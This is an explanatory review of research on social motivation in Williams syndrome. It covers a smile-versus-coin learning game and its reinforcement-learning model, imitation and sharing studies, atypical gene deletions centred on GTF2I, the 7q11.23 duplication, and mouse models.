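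A combination of stronger attraction to friendly people and weaker wariness of strangers best fits the evidence. It would explain why people with Williams syndrome often rate happy faces highly but still say they would avoid an angry person. Even someone with little wariness can learn to heed a warning as clear as anger. A stranger who smiles but means harm gives no such warning, and the smile makes approaching more attractive.

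The mix of strong social drive, weak social fear and weak restraint probably differs from person to person. One child may be sociable mainly because she loves company, and another because he rarely feels wary. They may need different help, since practice at pausing before speaking would do little for a child who can already pause but sees no reason to.

Drive and fear may also affect each other as a child grows up. An infant who is fascinated by faces and not wary of them will have many friendly encounters, which give the child more reason to like people and little to fear them. A small early difference in either could then become a large difference in both. Most of the participants in these studies were teenagers or adults, so the scans cannot show which difference came first.

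## Do social rewards carry more weight in learning?

People learn from rewards because they tend to repeat whatever they did just before one arrived. If people with Williams syndrome have an unusually strong social drive, they should learn more from a smile than from a reward that involves no people. In *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome*, Kleberg, Willfors and colleagues (2023) were the first to test this with a trial-and-error game. They expected people with the syndrome to learn better from smiles than from gold coins, and to benefit from the smiles more than other people did.

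### The balloon game

The researchers tested 25 people with Williams syndrome, 24 with intellectual disabilities and 56 typical people, all aged 6 to 51. Everyone in the second group had one of several other rare genetic conditions, none of which causes hypersociability. Parents' ratings of everyday skills did not differ reliably between the two groups with disabilities.

Each participant played two rounds of 75 choices between two balloons. One balloon won on two-thirds of trials and the other on one-third. Participants were told that one was better and that they had to work out which. One result was not enough to tell, because even the better balloon lost a third of the time.

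After a win, participants saw an animation of a smiling woman in one round and a pile of gold coins moving towards them in the other. The words "you won!" appeared in both rounds, so the smile and the coins conveyed the same information. After a loss in either round, participants saw a moving letter X and the words "you lost!". Some participants played the smile round first and others the coin round.

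### A model of trial and error

Kleberg and colleagues counted how often each person chose the better balloon, then fitted a mathematical model to the choices. In the model, a player keeps a running estimate of how good each balloon is. Let *C* be the estimate for the balloon the player has just chosen, *U* the estimate for the other balloon, and *r* the value of the result. After each result, the player updates the first estimate:

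new *C* = *C* + *α*(*r* − *C*)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the player got and what they expected. The learning rate, *α*, controls how much of that gap the player corrects. When *α* is 1, the latest result replaces everything the player had learned, and when it is near 0, the estimate barely changes.

The loss weight, *d*, sets the value of each result. A win counts as 1 − *d* and a loss as −*d*, so wins and losses matter equally at *d* = 0.5. At *d* = 0.7, a win counts as 0.3 and a loss as −0.7. A player with *d* = 1 would learn only from losses, and one with *d* = 0 only from wins.

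The model then turns the estimates into a probability of choosing the same balloon again:

chance of repeating = exp(*βC*) / (exp(*βC*) + exp(*βU*))

Here *β* is choice consistency, or how closely a player's choices follow the estimates. A player with a *β* of 0 picks at random, and one with a very high *β* almost always picks the balloon with the higher estimate.

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of the loss weight, *d*. Suppose both estimates start at 0, *α* is 0.5, *β* is 3, and the player updates only the chosen balloon. When *d* is 0.5, a first win is worth 0.5, which raises *C* to 0.25 and the chance of choosing that balloon again to 68%. A first loss lowers *C* to −0.25 and the chance to 32%. When *d* is 0.7, a first win raises *C* only to 0.15, while a first loss lowers it to −0.35.

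| Loss weight | Chance of repeating after a win | Chance of repeating after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.5 | 68% | 32% |
| *d* = 0.7 | 61% | 26% |

The player with the higher loss weight is less likely to stay with a balloon, whatever the result. In the model, this behaviour comes entirely from caring more about losses than about wins, though someone watching might call the player restless or inattentive.

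### The balloon not chosen

The model that Kleberg and colleagues used updates the estimate for the unchosen balloon as well as the chosen one. This is plausible, since players knew that one balloon was better and could treat a loss on one as evidence for the other. The model also fitted the choices better than models that updated only the chosen balloon. But updating both is still an assumption about how people learn, and *Computational mechanisms underlying latent value updating of unchosen actions* (2023) treats whether people revise their opinion of an option when they never see its result as an open question.

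The equation that Kleberg and colleagues print for this step also seems to contain a mistake:

new *U* = *U* + *α*(1 − *r* − *C*)

They describe it as the same equation as the first, but if it were, it would subtract *U* instead of *C*. The term 1 − *r* is also odd. It would turn a win into a loss if wins counted as 1 and losses as 0, but in this model they count as 1 − *d* and −*d*. With the example's numbers and *d* at 0.5, a first win would raise the values of both balloons to 0.25, so the player would have no reason to prefer the one that had just won. Replacing *C* with *U* would not help, because both start at 0.

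The equation works if the other balloon is given the same result with its sign reversed, so that a first win moves the two estimates to 0.25 and −0.25. Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, found brain activity that fits this kind of reversal, although their participants saw the results of both options. The printed equation is probably a misprint, and the researchers may well have fitted a sensible version. The mistake doesn't affect the counts of how often people chose the better balloon, which is a reason to trust those counts more than the exact estimates of *d*.

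### Smiles compared with coins

Only the group with Williams syndrome did reliably better with smiles. The first figure in each cell below is for coins and the second for smiles.

| Coins / smiles | Williams syndrome | Other disabilities | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better balloon | 59% / 63% | 61% / 62% | 68% / 66% |
| Repeated the last choice | 34% / 45% | 44% / 47% | 63% / 59% |
| Switched after a win | 44% / 32% | 36% / 32% | 23% / 27% |
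| Switched after a loss | 89% / 82% | 79% / 76% | 55% / 58% |

The Williams syndrome group showed statistically reliable increases in both correct choices and repeated choices. Neither of the other groups changed reliably on any measure. A direct comparison showed that the effect of smiles on correct choices differed between the groups (p = .006).

The practical benefit was small. Four percentage points is three more correct choices in a round of 75. These add about one win, because the better balloon often loses and the worse one sometimes wins.

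People with Williams syndrome switched after almost nine in ten losses when playing for coins. This does little harm in this game, because a player who switched after every loss and stayed after every win would choose the better balloon two-thirds of the time, about as often as the typical group did. Switching after a win does more harm, and people with the syndrome did so after 44% of wins with coins and 32% of wins with smiles. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .063), so it is only a likely explanation of how the smiles helped.

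The model's results are similar. Smiles lowered the loss weight in the Williams syndrome group (p = .027) but not reliably in the other two, and they had no reliable effect on learning rate or *β* in any group. A lower loss weight makes a player more likely to repeat a choice after either a win or a loss. If *d* fell from 0.7 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the chance of repeating would rise from 61% to 65% after a win and from 26% to 29% after a loss. In the study's summary, increased "choice consistency" means that people repeated choices more often, not that *β* increased.

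Even when the reward was a smile, people with Williams syndrome weighed losses more than wins, and more than typical people did. The group with other disabilities also weighed losses heavily, and both groups had higher learning rates than typical people, meaning they reacted more strongly to the latest result. These tendencies therefore don't seem particular to Williams syndrome. The researchers wondered whether sensitivity to losses contributes to anxiety, but people who weighed losses more were not reliably more anxious.

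Within the Williams syndrome group, people with a lower loss weight in the smile round chose the better balloon much more often (correlation −.88). Kleberg and colleagues took this as evidence that smiles improved performance by lowering the loss weight. They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence. The researchers calculated each person's loss weight from the same choices they scored as correct or incorrect, so the two were likely to be related. The correlation also compares different people in one round. A better test would be whether the people whose loss weight fell most between rounds also improved most.

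### A special effect without superior learning

A social reward could carry extra weight because it matters more to a person than other rewards do, or because it matters more to that person than to other people. The balloon game gives good evidence of the first for people with Williams syndrome. Smiles helped them more than coins did, and the group with other disabilities showed no similar effect, so intellectual disability is an unlikely explanation. Typical people usually learn about as well from smiles as from money or symbols, according to earlier research that Kleberg and colleagues review, although the results are mixed.

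The evidence for the second is less direct. People with Williams syndrome made 63% correct choices with smiles, still slightly below the typical group's 66%, so the result doesn't suggest that they are unusually good at learning from people. But their lower score doesn't show that smiles mattered less to them, because they were also worse at the game without smiles. Smiles could have improved their performance more than the typical group's and still left them with a lower score.

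Other research shows that the difficulty is more general. *Why do individuals with Williams syndrome or Down syndrome fail the Weather Prediction Task* reports that people with either syndrome also do badly at a learning task in which they must predict the weather from clues that are sometimes wrong.

It is also unclear why the smiles helped. Dichter and colleagues distinguish between wanting a reward, enjoying it, learning from it and repeating an action out of habit. The balloon game measures learning. People with Williams syndrome may have learned more from the smiles because they enjoyed them more, but the smiles may also have kept their attention on the game. All three groups rated both the smile and the coins as pleasant.

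The coins may have been a weak reward. They were only pictures of money that nobody could spend, whereas a picture of a smile keeps much of the appeal of a real one. A harder test would compare smiles with a non-social reward that each person loves, such as a favourite snack. If people still learned more from smiles, it would be difficult to attribute the result to the coins' weak appeal.

The groups of people with disabilities were small, and the study could reliably detect only medium to large effects. Only 12 of the 105 participants played in a research centre, while the others played at home over the internet. Parents or support workers helped the people with disabilities get started. These helpers were told not to give advice during the game, but the researchers could not check whether they complied. Ten participants repeated the game in a research setting with similar results, though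 only two had Williams syndrome.

### Disapproving faces

The game had no social losses, such as a frown after a bad choice, so the study can't show whether disapproval also carries extra weight for people with Williams syndrome. If all social signals matter more to them, they should learn more from a frown than from a letter X. If only friendly signals matter more, they would be quick to learn that approaching people brings smiles but slow to learn that it can also annoy them. This second pattern would help explain why, as Capitão and colleagues noted, people with the syndrome keep seeking contact after others reject them.

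Goldman, Burack and Shulman (2016), in *Learning from facial expressions in individuals with Williams syndrome*, gave 12 people with the syndrome, aged 10 to 28, a task in which a happy or angry face showed whether they had done the right thing. The participants could use the faces to adjust their behaviour about as well as typical children of the same mental age, but only when the task was otherwise easy. The study did not compare the faces with non-social feedback, so it can't show whether an angry face carries more weight than a symbol such as an X.

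The result does suggest that people can fail to use even a clear signal when they have too much else to think about. Someone talking to a stranger has to listen, plan a reply and remember not to stand too close, and so may learn very little from an irritated look.

### Copying a playful adult

People also learn by copying others, and young children do this partly for fun or to feel close to someone. In *Social affiliation motives modulate spontaneous learning in Williams syndrome*, Vivanti, Hocking and colleagues (2016) compared 21 preschoolers with Williams syndrome and 36 with autism. Both groups were around four years old and had similar overall ability.

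In the first experiment, each child sat on a mat opposite two adults. One adult did something pointless with a toy, such as swinging a toy policeman like a pendulum, while looking surprised and happy. The other did something pointless with a different toy and showed no emotion. Neither asked the child to do anything. A child scored two points for copying the action, one for playing with the same toy in another way and none for anything else. The researchers converted the total to a score out of 100.

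Children with Williams syndrome averaged 46.5 for copying the playful adult and 29.9 for copying the neutral one. Autistic children averaged 23.6 and 19.1, which was not a reliable difference. The two groups copied the neutral adult at roughly similar rates, but the children with Williams syndrome copied the playful adult much more than the autistic children did.

Two further experiments removed the social purpose. In one, a video showed an unemotional adult opening a container in two steps, and the child then got the same container with a toy inside. In the other, the children had to find out by trial and error how a toy worked, such as which coloured marker could draw. The two groups did not differ reliably on either task. This fits the idea that playful company affected the children with Williams syndrome, and makes a general advantage in copying or learning less likely.

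But the results were less clear when the children watched playful and neutral adults on video. Both the children with Williams syndrome and the autistic children copied the playful adult more, and the increase did not differ reliably between the groups. Only the children with Williams syndrome looked longer at the playful adult's face than at the neutral one's. This did not seem to distract them from what the adult was doing, since they looked at the action for about as long in both kinds of video.

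In these experiments, the adult was playful before the child had done anything, whereas the smile in the balloon game came after a correct choice and could reward it. This playfulness may have drawn the child's attention or made the child want to join in. Both effects would fit a strong social drive, but only the balloon game shows a smile strengthening the choice that led to it.

The larger problem is that the study compared children with Williams syndrome only with autistic children. As in other comparisons with autism, the difference could reflect a weak response in the autistic children and an ordinary one in those with Williams syndrome. In earlier research that Vivanti and colleagues cite, typical two-year-olds also copied friendly adults more than aloof ones. The team tried the tasks on 20 typical preschoolers to check that the tasks worked, but did not match these children to the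 other groups or use them as a comparison group.

A later experiment included a better comparison, but with a different syndrome. Micheletti, Vivanti and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation in Angelman syndrome*, tested people with this genetic condition, which causes severe intellectual disability, little or no speech, and frequent smiling and laughter. They also seem to have a strong desire for contact. The participants copied 74% of a playful adult's actions and 46% of a neutral adult's. Typical children of similar mental age copied 69% and 62%, and the difference between their two rates was not statistically reliable.

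Typical children responded only slightly to playfulness, which makes it more plausible that the larger response in Williams syndrome was unusual. The comparison isn't proof, because the typical children were only about two years old and the two studies scored copying differently. The Angelman results also show that a strong response to playful adults is not unique to Williams syndrome. It may occur in any condition that makes people especially eager for company.

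### Giving rewards away

Foti, Costanzo and colleagues (2024) used established tests of sharing and fairness to compare what people with Williams syndrome and typical people do with rewards they could keep. They concluded that social motivation can be enough to produce generous sharing, even in people who have trouble understanding others. The participants with Williams syndrome could learn to be more generous, but they could also refuse a division that left them worse off, so they still cared about their own share despite their interest in other people.

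Generosity is harder to interpret than a choice between balloons. A child who gives away a sweet may enjoy seeing the other person pleased, or may have learned that adults approve of sharing. Researchers would have to vary whether the other person smiles and whether an adult is watching to tell these explanations apart.

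## Which missing genes matter, and does an extra copy do the opposite?

The deletion that causes Williams syndrome removes one copy of about 26 genes, and most of them may have nothing to do with how people treat strangers. To find out which genes affect this behavior, researchers look for people whose deletion is unusually short or begins in an unusual place. Shepelev and colleagues estimate that about 1% of people with the syndrome have such a deletion, while other estimates range from 2% to 5%.

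If a girl is missing a copy of every gene in the stretch except one, and she is wary of strangers, then losing a copy of that one gene may be what makes other people with the syndrome so forward. A boy who is missing a copy of only that gene and hugs strangers would be stronger evidence, since no other gene in the stretch could be the cause.

Such clean cases are hard to find because a deletion removes an unbroken run of neighboring genes. GTF2I is the last gene in the usual deletion, next to GTF2IRD1, a related gene that also regulates other genes. A deletion that stops a little early may spare GTF2I alone or both genes.

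Research on drawing and copying patterns, which most people with the syndrome find hard, shows how this method can mislead. *Genetic contributions to visuospatial cognition in Williams syndrome* (Broadbent, Farran and colleagues, 2014) describes two families whose affected members had lost one copy of both the elastin gene and its neighbour LIMK1. They had narrowed arteries and trouble with patterns. Elastin is not active in the brain, so researchers attributed the trouble with patterns to LIMK1. Later, other researchers tested two people who had lost copies of only those two genes, and both did normally on spatial tasks.

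### Four unusual deletions

Four children with unusual deletions provide much of the evidence about social behaviour.

| Child | Intact copies of GTF2IRD1 | Intact copies of GTF2I | Other genes with a missing copy | Social behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korenberg's girl | 1 | 2 | Nearly all the others in the stretch | Shy with strangers |
| HR, a girl aged 11 | 1 | 2 | Nearly all the others in the stretch | Part of the usual Williams syndrome profile |
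| JB, a boy aged 14 | 2 | 1 | About 20, mostly beyond the stretch | More like autism |
| Girl from an autism study | 1 | 1 | Some at the end of the stretch and others beyond it | Typical of Williams syndrome, with autism |

In 2001, a genetic counsellor told the geneticist Julie Korenberg about the first girl, who was then 14 months old. According to The Transmitter's news report *Gene ties trust hormone to Williams syndrome and autism*, the girl had the facial features of Williams syndrome and a heart defect, but no developmental delay. By the time she was two, her caregivers confirmed that she was shy around strangers and did not stare at people's eyes.

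Dai, Bellugi and colleagues (2009), in *Is it Williams syndrome?*, mapped her deletion. She had great difficulty with block patterns and putting objects together, but her overall test scores were 1.5 to 3 standard deviations above the average for the syndrome. The researchers suggested that losing GTF2IRD1 contributes to the spatial difficulties and the facial features, and that losing GTF2I may contribute to the interest in strangers.

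HR has almost the same deletion, but she showed part of the usual social profile. Karmiloff-Smith, Broadbent and colleagues (2012) reported this in *Social cognition in Williams Syndrome*, after giving her a large set of tests and questionnaires about how she perceived and understood other people. If losing GTF2I caused the whole profile, she should have shown none of it. But the tests covered much more than approaching strangers, so GTF2I could still matter for approach while other genes affect how well a person understands people.

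Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues contrasted HR with JB, whom they described as missing only four genes at the far end of the stretch. JB has lost part of one copy of GTF2I, so he might have been unusually outgoing if that gene were the main cause of hypersociability. Instead, his profile was closer to autism. But Broadbent and colleagues published a more exact map two years later, which shows that his deletion continues well beyond the stretch and includes 21 genes. Any of the genes other than GTF2I could have affected how he behaves with people.

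*An atypical deletion of the Williams–Beuren syndrome interval* (Edelmann, Prosnitz and colleagues, 2007) describes the last child, whom the researchers found during a genetic study of autism. She met the criteria for autism but also had the thinking and behaviour typical of Williams syndrome, which the researchers defined as including an overly friendly personality. Most of the genes in the usual deletion were intact, so her case is the best evidence that losing GTF2I and its close relatives is enough to produce much of the profile. Her deletion extends beyond the usual stretch, which the researchers thought might explain her autism.

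JB and this girl have similar deletions but differ socially. One possible reason is that JB kept both copies of GTF2IRD1 and she did not, but two children can also differ for many reasons unrelated to the deletion.

### Francke's objection

Uta Francke, a geneticist at Stanford who studies mouse models of the syndrome, told The Transmitter that single cases like Korenberg's girl share a weakness, because people with the full deletion vary a great deal and some have fairly normal social behaviour. The girl might therefore have been shy even if she had lost a copy of GTF2I. Francke said that a hypersociable patient who was missing only GTF2I would persuade her, "but we don't have that".

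The strength of this evidence depends on how common shyness is among children with the full deletion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of typical children are shy with strangers and one in ten children with the full deletion are. If keeping GTF2I makes a child as likely to be shy as a typical child, the girl had a 50% chance of being shy. If GTF2I makes no difference, she had a 10% chance. Her shyness is five times as likely if GTF2I matters, so it is useful evidence. But if three in ten children with the full deletion are shy, it is less than twice as likely, and her case is only weak evidence.

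The objection is fair, although researchers did not pick this girl for her shyness. The counsellor reported her because she was developing normally, before anyone had confirmed how she behaved with strangers. The objection is also weaker against the girl from the autism study, because she showed the Williams syndrome profile with most of the genes intact. Francke helped report that case, but the girl is still not the patient Francke asked for, because she was missing other genes as well.

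Researchers don't know why people with the same deletion differ in social behaviour, so they can't allow for the cause when they interpret a single case. *Exome sequencing of 85 Williams–Beuren syndrome cases* examined the protein-coding parts of people's DNA and ruled out differences there as a major reason for the variation. The cause could still lie in other DNA, in how people grow up, or in chance events during development.

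Differences in IQ also make these cases harder to interpret. Lucy Osborne, a geneticist at the University of Toronto, told The Transmitter that people who keep both copies of GTF2I have IQs about 20 points higher on average than others with the syndrome. A child with a higher IQ may learn more easily when to be careful with strangers, so Korenberg's girl may be cautious partly for that reason, even if GTF2I has no direct effect on how much she wants company.

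Even the link with general development is uncertain. *Atypical deletion of Williams–Beuren syndrome reveals the mechanism of neurodevelopmental disorders* (2022) described nine people with atypical deletions. One was missing a copy of both GTF2I and GTF2IRD1 but developed normally, while the other eight kept both genes but did not develop normally. The researchers concluded that genes at the other end of the stretch matter just as much. Because the finding is about general development, it doesn't show that GTF2I is unimportant for friendliness, but it does show how easily a small group of cases can suggest a different conclusion.

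A deletion can also change the activity of genes it leaves in place. Shepelev and colleagues point out that large rearrangements in this region alter how the DNA folds, which can affect genes on either side. A person may therefore have both copies of a gene that still doesn't work as usual.

GTF2I remains the leading candidate because several kinds of evidence point to it, including experiments on mice. But *Essential role of the N-terminal region of TFII-I in viability and behavior*, one of the mouse studies, concludes that the effects of losing several genes add up and that GTF2I is "one of the main players". That description fits the human cases better than "the gene for friendliness" does.

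### People with an extra copy

Researchers first described 7q11.23 duplication syndrome, in which people have three copies of the stretch, in 2005. Most people with it have trouble producing speech sounds, and many are anxious with other people. At least 60% have an anxiety disorder. About 29% have selective mutism, meaning they consistently can't speak in some social situations, such as at school, but can in others. About 20% have autism.

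These rates may be too high for people with the duplication in general, because those whose anxiety or speech problems bring them to a clinic are more likely to be counted. The duplication's signs are milder and more varied than those of Williams syndrome, and doctors probably miss many cases. In about 27% of cases, the child inherited the duplication from a parent, whose symptoms are often so subtle that doctors notice them only after diagnosing the child.

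*7q11.23 Microduplication Syndrome* (2020), a clinical study of a fairly small group, found a wide range of anxiety disorders, not necessarily social ones, and suggested that autism may affect only a small proportion of people with the duplication. A few participants behaved in a socially disinhibited way, which would be surprising if an extra copy simply had the opposite effect to a missing one.

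The best-known comparison concerns separation anxiety, an intense fear of being apart from a parent or another close person. Mervis and colleagues (2012), in *Duplication of GTF2I results in separation anxiety in mice and humans*, found that 30% of children aged 4 to 12 with the duplication met the criteria for a separation anxiety disorder, compared with fewer than 5% of children with Williams syndrome and fewer than 5% of children in the general population. Osborne had reported about 26% at an earlier conference, according to Science News' *Chromosome glitch tied to separation anxiety*, but the two figures probably include many of the same children.

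Children with the duplication have an extra copy of every gene in the region, so these rates alone can't show that GTF2I is responsible. Mervis and colleagues bred mice with different numbers of copies of the mouse version, Gtf2i, then separated the pups from their mothers and recorded their ultrasonic calls. Pups with extra copies called more than pups with one or two copies. Because the mice differed only in this gene, the experiment is much better evidence about GTF2I than the human cases. The meaning of the calls is less clear, since pups may call when they are cold or hungry as well as when they are anxious.

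The results show that extra copies increase separation anxiety, but only suggest that losing a copy reduces it. Children with Williams syndrome had about the same low rate of separation anxiety disorder as other children, and the increase in calling appeared only in pups with more than two copies. Because the disorder affects fewer than 5% of children, a small reduction would be easy to miss.

### The dose argument

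People with one copy of the stretch approach strangers more readily than people with two, and people with three often hold back. Social motivation may therefore be a quantity that can be too high or too low, set partly by the number of gene copies. *Cognitive-behavioral phenotypes of Williams syndrome are associated with genetic variation* (2014) makes a similar argument, suggesting that some genes in the stretch are sensitive to dose, so that a missing copy and an extra copy push anxiety, language and social behaviour in opposite directions.

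The argument is attractive because losing or gaining a copy of a gene in this stretch can have opposite effects. With one copy of the elastin gene, the aorta tends to be too narrow. About 46% of people with the duplication, who have three copies, have a widened aorta.

The dose argument can hold even if the two syndromes are not equally far from average. If each copy of a gene makes the same amount of product, losing one halves the total, while gaining one increases it only by half. A person would need four copies to double it. A few people have four, and Shepelev and colleagues report that these people have a condition that resembles the duplication syndrome but is more severe. We would expect this from a dose effect, but having four copies is so rare that researchers have little evidence about these people's social behaviour.

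A bigger problem is that the two syndromes may not be opposites on the same scale. A child with the duplication who hides behind her mother may have little desire for contact (a low *D* in the supermarket example), or she may have an ordinary or even strong desire for it but also a lot of fear (a high *F*). Social anxiety and selective mutism are better evidence of fear than of a lack of interest, since many shy children badly want friends.

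Separation anxiety fits a low social drive even less well. A child who screams when her father leaves the classroom wants to be with someone. She may be anxious about the other people in the room, or care too much about her father to let him go. Neither would mean that she finds human contact unrewarding.

The evidence from people therefore supports a dose effect on social fear better than one on social drive. People with too few copies tend to be unusually unwary of others, while people with too many tend to be very wary. A dose effect on fear would also fit the amygdala's weak response to threatening faces in Williams syndrome. But the evidence for a stronger drive, such as the effort toddlers make to win an adult's attention, has no counterpart in the duplication syndrome.

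Speech could also explain part of the contrast. Most people with Williams syndrome eventually talk fluently, which makes it easier to start a conversation with a stranger. A child with the duplication who knows people struggle to understand her has a good reason to stay quiet, even if her social drive is typical.

Results from mice are mixed. *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* (2017) found that mice missing a copy of the gene were more sociable than usual, but mice with an extra copy were not less sociable. However, Shepelev and colleagues cite an experiment in which increasing the gene's activity disrupted social behaviour.

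### What the two syndromes share

Many of the features that are common in one syndrome are also common in the other, which suggests that the two are not opposites in general.

| Feature | Williams syndrome | Duplication syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Any anxiety disorder | About 80% | At least 60% |
| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder | About 65% | About 35% |
| IQ in the range of intellectual disability | About 75% | About 18% |
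| Autism | 10–20% | About 20% |

These figures come from different studies with different methods, so small gaps between the columns mean little. All four features are more common in both syndromes than in the general population. Chen and colleagues also list attention problems, anxiety and intellectual disability among the shared features.

Shared features don't refute the dose argument, because the stretch contains many genes and they needn't all work in the same way. The effects of some may rise or fall steadily with the number of copies, as the elastin gene's do. Others may work best at the usual amount, so that too little and too much both disturb development and could produce the same features.

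Anxiety is common in both syndromes, but its typical form differs. *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model* (2023) notes that people with the duplication are more likely to have social and separation anxiety than the non-social fears typical of Williams syndrome. Comparing only the overall rates of anxiety disorders would miss this difference.

Autism fits the argument less well, because it seems to be about as common in Williams syndrome as in the duplication syndrome. Both rates could be high if autism depends on more than how much company a person wants, but then autism in the duplication syndrome is poor evidence of a low social drive.

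Researchers could test the argument more directly by giving the same measures of social reward to people with Williams syndrome, people with the duplication, and people with the usual two copies. One option is the balloon game, in which people with Williams syndrome learned more from smiles than from coins. If the number of copies sets social drive, typical people should benefit less from the smiles, and people with the duplication should benefit least. If the number of copies mainly affects fear, people with the duplication might learn well from smiles on a screen but still avoid strangers in person.

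### Common variants of GTF2I

Most people have two copies of GTF2I, but the gene's DNA sequence varies slightly. If the gene influences social behaviour, some of its common variants might be linked to small differences in how social people without either syndrome are.

There is some evidence of this. The 2014 study that set out the dose argument also reported that, in healthy people, variants of GTF2I were associated with traits resembling the Williams syndrome profile. Another study, listed in the gene database DisGeNET, concluded that variation in the gene affects how closely a person's general anxiety is related to their brain's response to unpleasant social signals. *Gtf2i-encoded transcription factor Tfii-i regulates myelination via Sox10 and Mbp regulatory elements* (Levy, Rokach and colleagues, 2025) cites further links between the gene and both anxiety and autism.

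The first two studies measured different things, so neither replicates the other. Replication matters because common variants usually have tiny effects on behaviour, and researchers who test several variants against several traits will find some associations by chance. A variant is also much harder to interpret than a missing copy. Unless researchers know whether the variant makes the gene more or less active, they can't conclude from an association with anxiety or friendliness that higher and lower doses of the gene have opposite effects.

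## How does a missing gene copy reach social behaviour?

GTF2I encodes TFII-I, a protein that attaches to DNA and regulates other genes. When a person makes less of this protein, those genes may become too active or not active enough. This could change how brain cells grow, how they connect or how quickly they pass on signals, and any of these changes could affect how someone behaves with strangers. The other missing genes may also have effects. Researchers cannot remove genes from people to find out which steps matter, so most of the evidence comes from mice.

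### Mice missing half of the stretch or all of it

Mice have almost all of the genes deleted in Williams syndrome, in a matching stretch of their chromosome 5. In 2009 Li, Francke and colleagues described two strains of mice, each missing one copy of about half this stretch. One deletion covers seven genes, from Gtf2i to Limk1, and the other runs from Limk1 to Fkbp6. When the researchers crossed the strains, some offspring inherited both deletions, which together cover the whole stretch. But both deletions include Limk1, so these mice have no copy of that gene, while people with Williams syndrome still have one.

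The researchers used two common tests of sociability. In the partition test, a barrier with holes separates two mice, and researchers time how long one mouse stays near the barrier. In the chamber test, a mouse starts in the middle of a three-chamber box. In a typical version, one side chamber holds an unfamiliar mouse under a wire cup and the other an object under a similar cup. The mouse can move freely for 10 or 15 minutes.

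Chen and colleagues report that all three kinds of mice showed unusual interest in another mouse in the partition test. In the chamber test, only mice missing the half with Gtf2i spent more time than usual with the other mouse, whether or not they were also missing the other half. One or more of the seven genes in that half therefore seems to matter most, although the partition test suggests that the other half also contributes.

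In The Transmitter's *Williams syndrome mouse hones in on genetic culprits*, Francke suggested breeding the Williams syndrome mice with mice that have features of autism, to see whether the two abnormalities would cancel out. Even if they did, the two conditions might not be opposites, because low fear inherited from one parent could hide a weak desire for company inherited from the other.

Segura-Puimedon, Sahún and Velot (2014) solved the Limk1 problem by removing almost the whole stretch from one chromosome (*Heterozygous deletion of the Williams–Beuren syndrome critical interval in mice*). Most of the deleted genes then produced about half the usual amount of RNA, the working copy of a gene's instructions. The mice had a normal lifespan, and they were hypersociable, easily startled by noise and poor at remembering where something frightening had happened. In 2025, another team reported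 similar behaviour in mice with a slightly longer deletion (*A Del(5Ncf1-Fkbp6) mouse model of Williams syndrome*).

The first social tests of complete-deletion mice used only males. In *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model*, Nygaard and colleagues tested both sexes and also measured how hard the mice would work for company. A mouse had to poke its nose into a hole to open a door, which gave it 12 seconds with an unfamiliar mouse. In the last stage, the first opening took three pokes and each later one took three more than the one before, so the tenth took 30 pokes and the first ten took 165 in total.

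The complete-deletion mice worked harder for contact than their normal littermates. This is better evidence of a strong social drive than time spent near another mouse, because standing still takes no effort. It isn't proof, since a mouse with an ordinary drive but less fear might also work harder for contact.

Nygaard and colleagues then restored Gtf2ird1 to its normal level in some complete-deletion mice. These mice were as sociable as before, so losing Gtf2ird1 is unlikely to be the main cause. This leaves Gtf2i as the obvious candidate, and *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* found that losing one copy of that gene alone made mice more sociable.

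Even so, the two genes do not explain all of the deletion's effects. In *Gtf2i and Gtf2ird1 mutation do not account for the full phenotypic effect of the Williams syndrome critical region in mouse models*, Kopp and colleagues (2019) compared mice that had the complete deletion with mice that had mutations in both genes. The complete deletion changed the animals' communication, movement and fear learning in ways that the two mutations did not, so other genes in the deleted stretch must matter too.

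That result is less informative about friendliness, because the complete-deletion mice in this laboratory's earlier work did no better than normal mice in the chamber test. Nygaard and colleagues suspect that the effect was hidden because those mice had one parent from a generally less sociable strain. If so, the effects of losing these genes depend on the rest of an animal's DNA, and the same may be true of people.

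### What a mouse's time near another mouse can stand for

A mouse that stays beside a stranger may want company, or it may be less afraid than other mice or slow to recognise an animal it has already met. Joseph Buxbaum, whose team studied mice missing one copy of Gtf2i, told The Transmitter that these mice were "really interested in the new mouse" and took longer than normal mice to get used to it. Lucy Osborne pointed out that they might just have a poor memory. A mouse that forgets a visitor will keep investigating it as though it had just arrived.

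The usual way of scoring the chamber test can also make a mouse look more sociable just because it avoids the object. Many researchers divide the time a mouse spends near the stranger by the time it spends near the object. Suppose a normal mouse spends 180 seconds near the stranger and 120 near the object, for a score of 1.5. A mouse that spends the same 180 seconds near the stranger but only 90 near the object scores 2. Buxbaum noted that his mice were "very uninterested in the novel object", and an anxious mouse might well avoid unfamiliar things.

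Tests that require mice to work for contact avoid the problem of the object and make poor memory a less likely explanation. But they can't show that a mouse trusts anyone, because the stranger sits under a cup, where it can't cheat or hurt the mouse, and nobody has taught the mouse to be careful. We can learn about the wish to approach from these results, but much less about the poor judgement of strangers' intentions that puts people with the syndrome at risk. We can also learn little about kindness, since So and colleagues found no increase in empathy-related behaviour in mice missing either half of the stretch.

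Researchers sometimes put two mice into opposite ends of a narrow tube and count the one that backs out as the loser. Mice missing the half of the region that contains Gtf2i lost more often than usual. This is hard to explain by an excess of social drive, because the mice may be less dominant or may care less about getting past, and neither follows from a strong wish for company.

### From neurons to myelin

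The most detailed account of how Gtf2i might affect behaviour comes from *Neuronal deletion of Gtf2i, associated with Williams syndrome, causes behavioral and myelin alterations* (Barak, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). The account involves myelin, the fatty insulation that lets signals travel faster along many nerve fibres. Cells called oligodendrocytes make the brain's myelin by wrapping themselves around these fibres.

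Mice with no Gtf2i anywhere die as embryos, so Barak and colleagues removed the gene only from the forebrain's excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active. The removal began about 11 days after conception. These neurons lost both copies of the gene, whereas people with Williams syndrome lack one copy in every cell of the body.

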